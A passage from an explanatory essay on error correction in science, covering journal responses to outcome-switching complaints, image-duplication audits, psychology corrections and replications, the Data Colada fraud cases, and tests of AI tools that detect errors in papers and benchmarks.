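This is partly because the editors didn't agree that these were errors. *Annals* reviewed some of its articles and concluded that no discrepancy would change how readers should interpret the trial. The *New England Journal* denied that it had ever required authors to follow CONSORT and, like *JAMA*, said it lacked the space to report every outcome. Lack of space is a weak excuse, because the 67 papers had added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without saying so.

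*Annals* had a better point about the registries, whose entries it called outdated, vague or erroneous. The team used registry entries only when it couldn't find a protocol from before the trial, which was the case for 38 of the 67 trials, including all five in *Annals*. Goldacre and colleagues reply that the law in many places requires researchers to register their outcomes accurately, so a bad entry is a fault that the paper should disclose. That is reasonable, but some of the discrepancies may still have come from careless registration rather than selective reporting.

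Many of the discrepancies were also minor. The most serious were in the 13 trials that did not report a primary outcome, the main thing the researchers had said they would measure. Even if only those 13 deserved a correction, the journals corrected at most one.

The letters may have been harder to get published because they were part of a campaign. *JAMA* complained that they were repetitive and gave numbers without naming the outcomes. The team then rewrote its letters to *JAMA* with full details, and the journal rejected those as well. The *New England Journal* suggested that any interested reader could compare the documents, but this had taken the team one to seven hours per trial. Goldacre and colleagues had planned to keep checking new trials after the six weeks, but they gave up because of the workload and the rejections.

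### A field with problems in 40% of its papers

The 58 letters tested only whether journals act on reported errors, because the team had found the errors itself. A Dutch audit also gives an idea of how many errors go unnoticed in the first place.

René Aquarius and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center set out to review animal studies of subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleeding around the brain, to learn which treatments limited the early brain damage. Hundreds of compounds had apparently worked in animals, although doctors still had no effective treatment for patients. The animal results seemed too good to be true, as GPT-4's perfect score on the MIT questions had, and when the researchers looked more closely they found that some papers used the same images to represent different experiments.

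Aquarius, van de Voort and colleagues (2025) abandoned their original review and checked the papers' images instead, first by eye in a random sample of 80 papers and then in all 608 with Imagetwin, a program that compares images with a database of about 75 million others. In *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, they report that 243 of the papers (40%) had problems, nearly all of them with images.

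Nobody had publicly flagged 231 of the 243 papers before, although some were more than ten years old. Ordinary scrutiny after publication had therefore caught about 5% of them, and the true detection rate is lower if the audit also missed some problem papers. All of the papers had presumably also passed peer review, but referees miss most of the errors that researchers plant in manuscripts to test them, and these errors were harder to see. In 133 papers, an image overlapped with one in a different article, which a referee could hardly notice without software or a remarkable memory.

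The team reported the problems on PubPeer and to the journals. By the end of July 2025, publishers had corrected 55 of the 243 papers (23%) and retracted 19 (8%). They had also issued seven expressions of concern and marked five papers as under investigation. Nine of the 55 corrections left problems in place or contained new ones, so 65 papers (27%) had a retraction or a correction without known faults. One publisher replaced an image without notice, much as OpenAI had changed the figures in its Astra announcement. The publisher added a notice months later, after the team complained.

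These numbers separate the failure to find errors from the failure to act on them. Nine of the corrections and three of the retractions had nothing to do with the audit. Without it, publishers would have fixed only those 12 papers (5%), and more responsive editors could have done little about problems nobody had reported. After the audit, editors knew about nearly all of the 243 papers and had fixed 74, so they were now responsible for the delay.

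The figure of 74 will probably rise. Aquarius was still posting new reports on the last day of the count, and the software screening had ended only in late 2024. If these publishers are as slow as those in women's health, most of their decisions are still to come.

### A journal that checked its own papers

A reader prompted *Molecular and Cellular Biology* to go through its back issues by reporting possible image problems in a large number of papers, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal won’t look at allegations about papers more than six years old* (2017). Grens, in *Journal Cleans Up Image Archives*, calls the review an uncommon effort to clean up the literature.

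Elisabeth Bik, a microbiologist who is exceptionally good at spotting duplicated images, looked through 960 papers that one journal published from 2009 to 2016. Two colleagues checked the papers she flagged, and a paper counted only if all three agreed. The journal then confirmed the problems with forensic software and asked the authors for their original data. *Analysis and Correction of Inappropriate Image Duplication* (Bik, Fang and colleagues, 2018) reports that 59 of the papers (6.1%) had duplicated images. The journal corrected 41 of the 59 and retracted 5, for a combined 78%.

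The journal took no action on the other 13 papers. The preprint by Bik and colleagues gives slightly different totals of 42 corrections and 12 papers without action. The researchers explained those 12 in an interview for Retraction Watch's *35,000 papers may need to be retracted for image doctoring* (2018). Two came from laboratories that had closed, four were settled in correspondence, and six were past the journal's six-year limit. Counting the four settled cases, the journal dealt with 51 of the 59 papers (86%).

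Errors were easier to correct here than in the other cases for several reasons. The journal didn't need persuading because its former editor-in-chief and its publisher's ethics manager were among the audit's authors. Most of the papers were recent enough for authors to still have their data. Bik looked only for images duplicated within a single paper, which are easier to explain as a mistake in assembling a figure than images that also appear in someone else's article. She says the team trusted authors who called the duplication a mistake. Those authors could publish a correction without admitting to fraud, so they had much less reason to resist.

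So a journal with worse problems, like those in the brain haemorrhage papers, probably couldn't reach 78% just by trying harder. But the audit suggests that slow responses elsewhere aren't inevitable.

It also found that each problem in a published paper took an average of six hours of staff time, or about 350 hours for all 59. In a two-month trial, the journal then screened 83 accepted papers before publication and found problems in 12. These took half an hour each, so all 12 together took about as long as one published case. Screening can still miss problems that staff aren't looking for. The journal had already been checking images for several years, mainly for improper splicing, and 4% of the papers from that period still contained duplicated images.

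Few other journals have checked their papers this carefully. Bik and others surveyed more than 20,000 papers from 40 journals for an earlier paper, *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications*, and found duplicated images in about one in 25. Bik and colleagues combined that rate with the share of serious cases in the 2018 audit and estimated that some 35,000 biomedical papers from 2009 to 2016 deserved retraction. That is about twice the number of retractions Retraction Watch had recorded in all fields since the 1970s. The estimate depends on just five retractions, so its range is wide, from about 6,600 to 87,000.

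### How often the critics were wrong

Low correction rates would be less worrying if many of the complaints were mistaken. Three of the studies measured this:

| Study | What the critics alleged | Found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Goldacre and colleagues | 756 discrepancies in trial outcomes | 2 (0.3%) |
| Aquarius and colleagues | 250 suspicious papers | 7 (2.8%) |
| Shivantha and colleagues | 263 papers on which journals had decided | 30 (11%) |

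The critics made the final judgment in the first two rows, so those rates are minimums. Goldacre and colleagues published all their coding, and authors and editors had good reason to look for mistakes in it. The *New England Journal* gave journalists a list of nine supposed errors. The team rejected all nine and was plainly right about at least one, where the editors had confused the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after it. Another is more debatable because it depends on whether results at two and four weeks satisfy a plan to measure patients for "up to 8 weeks". Even if the journal had been right about all nine, the error rate would have been only 1.5%.

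Aquarius and colleagues cleared their seven papers after hearing from authors or editors, or after looking again. More papers may be cleared as other authors respond. The 2.8% also doesn't measure how often the critics would be wrong to suspect fraud. The American Society for Microbiology, which published Bik's audited journal at the time, now screens images with the same software. Its staff report in *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* that the most common causes of duplicates are placeholder images authors left in by accident and control images they reused on purpose. Aquarius and colleagues treat every problematic paper as possible misconduct, which is a reasonable basis for an investigation but would be unfair as a conclusion.

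The 11% comes from the journals, which have some interest in finding nothing wrong. It also varies in ways that are hard to attribute to the accuracy of the complaints. Wiley-Blackwell cleared 11 of the 37 papers it decided, while Taylor & Francis cleared one of about 70. Of the papers the team first reported in 2023, journals had cleared 12 of the 28 they had decided (43%), compared with 2 of 46 for 2020. The newer complaints may have been weaker, or journals may clear papers faster than they retract them, in which case the 43% will fall as the slower cases finish.

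Mistaken complaints explain only part of the low correction rate. If 11% of the 891 complaints were unfounded, about 790 papers deserved some kind of notice, and journals had issued one for 233 of them, or about 30%. If 43% were unfounded, journals would still have acted on fewer than half of the papers that deserved a notice.

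## Psychology: replications, correction notices and what readers do afterwards

Psychology has better evidence than biomedicine on how readers respond to errors, though biomedicine has better records of how journals handle them. Since 2012 psychologists have repeated hundreds of one another's experiments, and several teams have tracked how often other researchers cited the originals before and after a failed replication. Most found that citations fell slightly or not at all, and most later papers that cited the originals didn't mention the failure.

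Psychology also has Data Colada, a blog that has helped get several papers with altered data retracted. A researcher who wrote four of those papers sued the bloggers.

### One notice per hundred articles

Psychology journals publish about one correction for every 100 articles, according to *Correction notices in psychology*. Errors are much more common. In *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018) took 35 articles from the journal *Cognition* whose authors had posted usable data. They tried to reproduce one fairly simple set of results from each article and could not do so without help for 24 of the 35.

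The team could reproduce 11 of the 24 articles once the authors explained what they had done. The most common problem was that an article described its analysis too vaguely for anyone to repeat it. The other 13 articles (37% of all those checked) still had at least one number that was off by 10% or more or that the team could not recompute. The conclusions looked safe in ten of these, and the team could not tell for the other three. None of the errors moved a result across the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

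So most of the gap between 37% and 1% is probably errors that don't matter much. But the true share of articles with a wrong number is probably higher, because the team checked only one set of results per article and authors who share usable data may be more careful than average.

Three of the 24 teams of authors proposed correcting these errors, and by 2020 only one correction notice had appeared. *Psychological Science*, a leading journal, has a policy of not correcting errors that don't significantly affect the findings, but it also tells authors to follow the medical editors' guidelines, which call for correcting such errors. The journal's policy saves trouble, but it relies on authors to say whether their own mistake matters.

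Authors nearly always say that it doesn't. *Correction notices in psychology* examined 214 notices from three journals, of which 65 changed some of the results. Only three of the 65 said that the main conclusion had changed. Another 33 said that it still held, and 29 didn't say. Yet when the researchers compared the old and new numbers, 151 of the 476 that mattered had become less favourable to the paper's conclusion and 73 more favourable. (For the rest, they couldn't tell.)

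Some of the reassurance in correction notices comes from a template. *Frontiers in Psychology* gives authors a ready-made sentence saying that the error does not change the conclusions "in any way". Of the journal's 16 notices with changed results, 14 included an assurance that the conclusions held, compared with 3 of 19 in the *Journal of Affective Disorders*. The template sentence appears even when the error was a misspelled name.

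Open data at least makes errors easier to find. In March 2015, the journal *Cognition* began requiring authors to post their data, and the share of its articles with usable data rose from 6% to 49%. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because sharing was already becoming more common.

*Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes how easily a correction can go when the data are open and the authors cooperate. A paper had reported that women prefer more attractive makeup when their testosterone is high. A colleague who wanted to use its data in a workshop happened to notice that the analysis did not allow the effect to vary from woman to woman, which makes false positives more likely. The authors checked for a couple of days, found that the result was no longer significant, and asked the journal to retract the paper. The case is one of 13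 that Rohrer and colleagues collected after inviting psychologists to say publicly that they had lost confidence in a finding because of their own mistakes.

### How journals handle criticism

A critic who can't persuade the authors can write to the journal, if it accepts critiques. Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues (2022), in *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines*, checked the policies of the 15 highest-ranked journals in each of 22 fields. Of the 330 journals, 207 (63%) offered a way to publish critiques, including all 15 in clinical medicine but only two in mathematics. Two thirds of the journals that offered no way to do so belonged to the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidelines require members to allow debate after publication, on their own site or an external one such as PubPeer.

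Many journals also limited the length of critiques and the time for submitting them. Among journals that stated a limit, the median was 1,000 words and 12 weeks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* allowed letters of 175 words within three weeks, which is hardly enough time to obtain a dataset, let alone reanalyse it. *Neurology* had a more sensible rule, an eight-week limit that didn't apply to critics who reported possible errors in the data or analysis.

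The team then took a random sample of 2,066 articles from 2018 in the journals that did accept critiques. Only 39 (1.9%) linked to a critique. Those 39 articles had drawn 58 critiques, 35 of them in clinical medicine and 8 in psychology and psychiatry. None was in computer science, but the study left out conferences, where that field publishes much of its work.

The critiques had little visible effect. Authors replied to 44 of the 58, and in 41 replies they said their conclusions stood. Two critiques (3%) led to a correction.

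That 3% isn't comparable with the correction rates from biomedicine. Most of the critiques disputed how the authors had interpreted their results, which a journal wouldn't normally correct. The team also excluded articles that journals had already retracted, so the most successful critiques would be missing. The study didn't assess whether the authors were right to stand firm. Only three of the 58 critiques concerned an article that said its data were available, and 51 contained no new data or analysis. Authors can dismiss an argument about interpretation more easily than a recalculation that gives a different answer.

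### Citations after a failed replication

Researchers often count citations to measure whether readers have accepted that a result was wrong. Readers who accept this should cite the result less, or cite it as a failure.

Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that citations fell 14% after the failure, compared with how citations to such papers normally rise and fall with age.

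Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, instead compared papers that failed to replicate with papers that replicated. Their 80 papers came from three large replication projects in psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed had on average 153 more citations. This gap had opened before anyone repeated the experiments, so the replications didn't cause it. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that referees may be more lenient with interesting results. They found no significant change in the gap after the replications, when a narrower gap would have been a sign of uptake.

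Two other studies used one project that repeated experiments published in leading psychology journals in 2008. *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* estimated that failed replications reduced citations of the original papers by 5% to 9% relative to successful ones, a difference that could have been due to chance. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* found little evidence of any change. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy took their psychology papers from the same project, so the three results are not independent.

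| Study | Papers | Main comparison | Effect of a failed replication on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 228 | The same papers before the failure | Down 14% |
| *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* | 98 | Papers that replicated | Down 5% to 9%, not significant |
| *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* | 95 | A contrast group | Little evidence of change |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 | Papers that replicated | No significant change |

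The disagreement arises partly because the studies make different comparisons. Following the same papers over time avoids comparing failures with successes, which were different kinds of paper to begin with. But it can't separate the effect of a failed replication from other changes in those years, such as many psychologists' growing wariness of small, surprising experiments during the 2010s. Comparing failures with successes deals with that problem, because such wariness should affect both groups. In Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's model, citations to both groups fell by about nine a year after the replications, relative to the growth predicted as papers aged. In a study of failures alone, a shared fall like this could look like an effect of failing.

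Serra-Garcia and Gneezy could, however, have missed a modest effect. They estimate that the gap of about 16 citations a year narrowed by 1.2, with a 95% range from 3.1 narrower to 0.6 wider. They also had only one to four years of citations after each project. Clark and colleagues followed papers until the end of 2022 and found that the decline grew with time.

In fact, the 14% seems to be only the immediate drop. Clark and colleagues' model has one term for that drop (−0.146 on a logarithmic scale) and another for each further year (−0.094). The first term alone reproduces their headline figure, since 24.09 expected citations × e^−0.146 ≈ 20.82. With both terms, the shortfall five years later would be

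1 − e^−(0.146 + 5 × 0.094) ≈ 46%.

Their alternative models give estimates from 19% to 57% for the same year. I doubt that failed replications alone caused so large a fall, because the studies that compared failed and successful replications should then have detected more of it. A modest decline that builds over several years would fit all four studies.

Citation counts also don't show how the citing papers describe a result. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a large sample of later papers that cited studies that had failed to replicate, and only 12% acknowledged the failure. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) looked more closely at four prominent failures. In each, many laboratories had tested an effect together, with 23 to 211 times as many participants as the original studies.

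One of the four concerned ego depletion, the idea that using willpower on one task leaves less for the next. Of the citations to the classic paper, 79% were favourable before the replication and 77% were afterwards. Only about a fifth of the papers that cited the classic paper also cited the replication. Readers responded somewhat more when a study on whether facial expressions affect emotions failed to replicate. Favourable citations fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of citing papers that mentioned the replication rose from 13% to 41% within three years.

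A researcher may have good reasons to believe the original, but of the 60 papers that cited both studies and still cited the original favourably, only 31 gave any.

Readers seem to respond better to a notice attached to the paper itself than to a failed replication, as the drop in repeated errors after oncology errata suggests. A replication is published separately, so someone who looks up the original may never see it.

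### When the replication is at fault

Even a well-run replication can miss a real effect by chance. Suppose researchers test 100 published effects, 50 of them real, with an 80% chance of detecting each real one. They would miss about 10 real effects, and nearly all of the 50 false ones would also fail to replicate. About one in six failed replications would be of a real effect. The huge studies that Hardwicke and colleagues followed are much less likely to miss an effect by chance, but they can still miss one if the experiment itself goes wrong.

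*Confounds in "Failed" Replications* (Bressan, 2019) describes several replications that went wrong, all from the project that repeated the 2008 studies. Participants in one original experiment spent eight minutes writing an essay to boost their self-confidence, and the median essay was 112 words long. The replicators ran theirs online with no set time and got a median of 29 words, so the essay may not have boosted anyone's confidence. In another replication, participants never properly learned the arithmetic problems whose effects were supposed to show up later. The project's database lists that replication as a success, which Bressan says is also a mistake.

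Bressan was the senior author of one of the studies that failed to replicate. It had reported that women with partners find single men more attractive during the fertile phase of their cycle. In the replications, the sets of photographs were unevenly distributed among the participants, and when Bressan adjusted for this, the effect reappeared.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because someone who searches the data for a reason why the result they wanted didn't appear has a good chance of finding one. Bressan accepts that the search came after the fact but argues that some faults can't be found any other way. A new experiment with evenly distributed photographs would be a better test. We also can't tell from the handful of cases how many of the project's failures were mistaken.

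Bressan is more convincing about what happened next. The original authors wrote responses, and most of these are now attached to the replication records, but the verdict in those records was still "failed" rather than "inconclusive". The replicators were apparently no quicker to amend their verdicts than the original authors were to amend theirs.

### Fifty thousand automatic reports

Readers can find some errors in psychology papers without the data. Papers usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, and the first two determine the third. If a paper reports "t(28) = 1.80, p = .03", something is wrong, because an ordinary two-sided test would give a p-value of about .08. Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten wrote statcheck, a free program that finds such results in an article and recalculates the p-values.

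In 2016 Chris Hartgerink of Tilburg University ran statcheck on about 50,000 papers and posted the reports on PubPeer, including those for papers where it found no errors. Some psychologists welcomed this as a service. Others were upset to find their names next to an automatic report that nobody had checked, and the German Psychological Society objected publicly. Statcheck can raise false alarms, for example when authors adjusted a p-value because they ran many tests. It also doesn't show whether the wrong number is the p-value or the test statistic, or whether the error matters.

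By 2020, some journals, including *Psychological Science*, had made statcheck part of formal review, either running papers through it before publication or asking authors to submit a clean report. A false alarm at that stage takes an author a few minutes to resolve and leaves no public record.

### Data Colada

Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson, professors who study behaviour, write the blog Data Colada. Their best-known cases began with a 2012 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which reported that people fill in a form more honestly if they sign it at the top instead of the bottom.

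In 2021, Data Colada's *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty* showed that someone had fabricated the data for one of a paper's three studies, an experiment with customers of a car insurer. Researchers who chose to stay anonymous had found most of the evidence. One of the paper's authors, quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, was "completely convinced". On 22 July, that author and two co-authors asked the journal to retract the paper. The journal retracted it nine years after publishing it.

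The bloggers said they didn't know for sure who had fabricated the data. Dan Ariely, the co-author who had supervised the experiment, has denied doing so. He told BuzzFeed News that "science works over time and things fix themselves". The bloggers were less confident and wrote that science should not leave dealing with fraud to a few frightened whistleblowers and bloggers.

That autumn they sent Harvard Business School a report on four studies co-authored by Francesca Gino, a professor there. One was another study from the same 2012 paper. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2023), in *Data Falsificada (Part 1)*, explain how they examined its spreadsheet:

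1. The rows were in order of experimental group and then of participant number, except for eight that were duplicates or out of place. No way of sorting the data would produce that order.
2. Those eight rows strongly favoured the paper's hypothesis. All were among the most extreme in their groups.
3. An Excel file contains a hidden list of the order in which to calculate its formulas. If someone moves a row, its place in that list stays the same. Participant 7 was in row 70, among the people who signed at the bottom. In the hidden list, however, this row came between rows 3 and 4, which held participants 3 and 10 of the control group. Someone had apparently moved participant 7 from one group to the other.

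The bloggers also reported that one of the displaced rows didn't fit their explanation, because it had moved only within its own group, which could not have helped the result. They acknowledged that they might not fully understand the hidden list.

The Data Colada bloggers sent Harvard an 18-page report. By their account, Harvard's own report was about 1,200 pages. Unlike the bloggers, the university could compare the posted data with the original files. For one of the studies, according to Data Colada, Harvard listed 104 rows in which someone had altered the participants' ratings.

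In June 2023 Harvard put Gino on leave and asked journals to retract the three papers that had not already been retracted. The bloggers who found the problems had reported them privately about 20 months earlier, and they published the first of their four posts a few days after the retraction requests. Unlike most of the private complaints that Paul Brookes tracked in biomedicine, their report went to an institution that had the original files and investigated thoroughly.

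Gino denies wrongdoing. In August 2023 she sued Harvard and the three bloggers for defamation. A federal judge dismissed the defamation claims in September 2024 but let part of the case against Harvard continue. Harvard fired her in 2025 (*Harvard Prof, an Expert on Honesty, Fired for Academic Fraud*, PJ Media, 2025). According to Poets&Quants (2025), Harvard has also countersued, alleging that she falsified a dataset to clear herself, which she denies. In July 2026 the case was still going on, with a trial scheduled for December (Simonsohn, 2026, *Metadata Falsificada*).

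The bloggers won, but it took about a year, and colleagues had to start a fundraising campaign to help with their legal costs. Critics with less support might have given up, as Brookes did when he closed his site after legal threats. The bloggers had also received an email that they took for a possible death threat, in January 2019, the day before they were due to publish a Data Colada post about another case. They talked to the police and the FBI, and did not publish a version of the post until June 2024.

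These risks give critics a reason to publish only their strongest cases. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson wrote in 2023 that they believed many more of Gino's papers contained fake data, "perhaps dozens", but they had reported only the four with the best evidence. That caution probably raises the share of published accusations that are correct, but it also leaves weaker suspicions unpublished, including some that are correct.

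## Automated checking: how well AI finds errors in papers and benchmarks

Bloggers and referees can closely read only a small share of what researchers publish. A language model can check a paper for less than 50 cents, so a small team can check thousands of papers that no critic would have picked. In recent tests, the best systems found 60% to 81% of the errors that experimenters planted in papers. AI is less reliable at judging whether an experiment supports its conclusion, and people still have to check the errors it reports.

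### A checker for published papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, describe a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5. It works from the paper's PDF alone:

1. One call to GPT-5 lists objective errors, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated numbers and contradictions between the text and a table.
2. A second call double-checks each item, removes the ones it considers false alarms, and marks those that could change a result or mislead a typical reader.
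3. A smaller model sorts the remaining errors by type, and GPT-5 suggests fixes.
4. People verify a sample.

The team ran the checker on 2,500 randomly chosen papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences and the journal TMLR. It flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, with an average of 4.66 per paper. More than half of the flags were about mathematics. Most of the errors were minor, but one invalidated three of a paper's four main theoretical results.

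To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83%). They were checking their own tool, and they had picked only papers with at least one flag marked as serious, so the rate may differ for other papers. Some false alarms came from the software that converts PDFs into text. In one case it dropped a square root sign, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong.

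To measure detection, they planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60%. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the average paper has about

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5

real errors, of which the checker finds 3.9.

Newer models find more errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine-learning papers, from small numerical slips to abstracts that contradicted the rest of the paper. GPT-5.5 found 81% of them when given long, detailed instructions. When given a one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11%. So a report that an AI found nothing wrong with a paper means little unless the reader knows which model was used and what it was asked to do.

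Human reviewers of medical papers found only a quarter to a third of planted errors, but this is hard to compare with AI results because the errors were different and the experimenter decides how hard they are. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, discarded a first set of errors planted in psychology papers because the models found them too easily, then made harder ones, partly by deleting information. The best system caught 71 of the 100 new errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. Evaluation claims can mislead in the same way, for instance by not mentioning how many attempts each model had.

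Flags about mathematics may be the least reliable. In the test by Zubeldia and colleagues, 67% of the leading systems' mathematical flags on unaltered machine-learning papers were false. The rate for Bianchi's checker was almost certainly lower. Mathematics accounted for 54% of its flags, so a 67% false rate there would have limited its overall precision to 64%. Its second call may have removed many of the false alarms. The 67% is also open to question, because part of Skepthical, the team's own entry in the comparison, judged the mathematical flags.

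### Judging the design of an experiment

Bianchi and colleagues told their checker not to comment on experimental design, the source of many inflated evaluation claims. The retries in the MIT preprint, for example, were a design flaw, which a paper can have even if every formula is correct. The checker recognised from memory that one paper had overstated the size of a dataset a hundredfold, so it might also have caught some of the low baselines in the reinforcement-learning papers, but only where it could recall the correct baseline.

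Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether models can judge experimental designs. They took experiments from highly rated conference papers and had an AI model turn each into a proposal, typically of about 1,000 words. The model then made a second version with one flaw, usually by changing about 2% of the text. The flaws included tuning one method more than its rival and letting information from the test set leak into the method. The benchmark has 1,858 pairs of proposals.

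The models picked the sounder design from each pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if they were right both times. Guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 43% because its answer often depended on which design came first.

A referee has a harder job because they see only one version of the paper. Ebadian and colleagues therefore also had the models rate each proposal separately, from 0 to 100. Opus 5 rated the sound design higher in 68.8% of pairs (counting ties as half), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

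The models often noticed the flaw and then excused it. One preferred a design that leaked information because the proposal disclosed the leak. Another accepted a flawed procedure because it was common practice. A third called the exclusion of certain failures a red flag, but called it a perfect solution when the designs were shown in the opposite order. Reviewers that treat common practice as a sign of quality will be little help in catching mistakes that many researchers make.

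Some of the benchmark's flaws are debatable. After people with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimated that 86% of the flaws were real and important, so even a perfect judge might lose points. The researchers also removed pairs that were easy for some models, which lowers the scores. On hard pairs, models did better when told that one of the designs was flawed. Telling them this might also make them report more flaws in sound papers, but the benchmark can't measure that because every pair contains a flaw.

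### Finding faulty benchmark questions

Dozens of models may already have taken a benchmark, and their results can reveal faulty questions. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) borrowed a method from educational testing. If the total score measures a single ability, stronger models should be more likely than weaker ones to answer each question correctly, so a question that mostly weaker models get right may be faulty.

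Suppose four models answer five questions, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

| Model | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Correlation with total | +0.77 | +0.89 | +0.89 | +0.77 | −0.89 | |

Q5 is the odd one out. The cause could be a marking error like one that Truong and colleagues found in the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, where the scoring code accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". If models A and B had written out the cents, they would have lost the mark for a correct answer.

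The method can also compare questions two at a time. It multiplies the number of models that got both questions right by the number that got both wrong, then subtracts the product of the number that got only the first right and the number that got only the second right. For Q1 and Q2 this gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2, and for Q2 and Q5 it gives 0 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4. Q5 gives a negative result with each of the other four questions. For their main test, Truong and colleagues used a more refined version, the tetrachoric correlation, and averaged it for each question over all the others.

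Four models are far too few in practice. If two of the four got Q5 right by luck, there is a one-in-six chance that they would be the two weakest. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The method also requires each model's result on each question, not just its total score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* page provides these results for 21,905 questions.

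Experts then checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty. Stanford HAI's article *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025) gives 84% as the precision across all nine benchmarks, but that was the highest result for any one of them. Still, the method can save a lot of reading. An earlier review found 88 invalid questions among 997 in GSM8K, so a random sample of 50 would include only about four invalid questions.

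Some errors don't show up in models' results. If the answer key is wrong and every model therefore fails the question, there are no differences between models to analyse. This would have been a problem for FrontierMath in 2024, when models failed nearly every question. A model that has memorised wrong answers from the key will also make those questions look normal. A sound question, meanwhile, can look odd if it requires a different skill from the rest.

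Truong and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and 98% of those it called invalid really were. But about 28 of the 30 or so invalid questions had marking problems, and only about one had a wrong answer key. The result shows that o1 can tell that "15.0" equals "15", but it provides almost no evidence about whether o1 can find wrong answer keys.

AI agents can also open a benchmark's files and read its tests. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, had agents audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and the agents reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. When people checked 56 of these faults, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. The team also compared the agents' findings with 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks,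 had independently proposed fixes for, which is a better test than using planted errors. The agents found 14 of the 21 (67%).

### Who checks the reports

Suppose someone runs Bianchi's checker on 1,000 papers, with 4.66 flags per paper and 83.2% precision:

- Flags: 4,660
- Real errors: about 3,880
- False reports: about 780

The computing would cost less than $500. At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 780 hours, or 19 working weeks, to check them all. Most of those hours would go to real but minor errors, and only 130 to false reports.

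False reports are a bigger problem for authors. If they fell on papers at random, about 54% of the papers would get at least one. Anyone who posted all the flags publicly without checking them, as Hartgerink did with the statcheck reports, would wrongly accuse the teams behind those papers of a mistake.

Checking only the flags marked as serious would limit the work to about 270 of the 1,000 papers, but it would miss more than a quarter of the serious errors. People judged 86 of the 263 confirmed errors to be serious, and the checker had marked only 62 of those as serious.

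Other tools produce far more output. GPT-5.5 caught 71 planted errors in Litvak's ten papers but made 512 comments in total, and nobody checked whether the others were right. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) describes a program that found 67 of 68 planted reference errors without a false alarm, yet made 65 findings per paper on real manuscripts. An AI judge assessed 379 of these findings and called 60% false and only 14% correct. The main cause of the false findings was a crude search for cited works, but the example shows that a tool can do very well on planted errors and still waste its users' time.

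Asking a model whether a paper is wrong can be even less useful. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B reported "clear errors" in almost every published article it was given. A spot check of claims by several models found that some were wrong and others were about trivia, such as a missing decimal point. Someone who wants to discredit a paper can now get a list of alleged errors in minutes, and the paper's authors may need days to answer it.

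AI can also help correct errors, but people have to check its corrections too. Bianchi and colleagues report in their abstract that their checker can correctly fix 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies, but that figure is the share of its suggested fixes that were right (157 of 207). It suggested no fix for another 33 errors, so it correctly fixed 157 of 240, or 65%. An editor who accepted every suggestion would leave errors in place and might add new ones.

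Biomedical journals already leave most complaints without a correction, and thousands of extra reports would probably make this worse unless the journals hired more staff. In its image audit, the microbiology journal spent six hours on each problem in a published paper and half an hour on each problem found before publication. At those rates, correcting 3,880 errors would take more than 23,000 hours after publication, or about 1,900 hours before it. Many of the checker's findings are simpler than a duplicated image, but the comparison suggests that automated detection will help most before publication.

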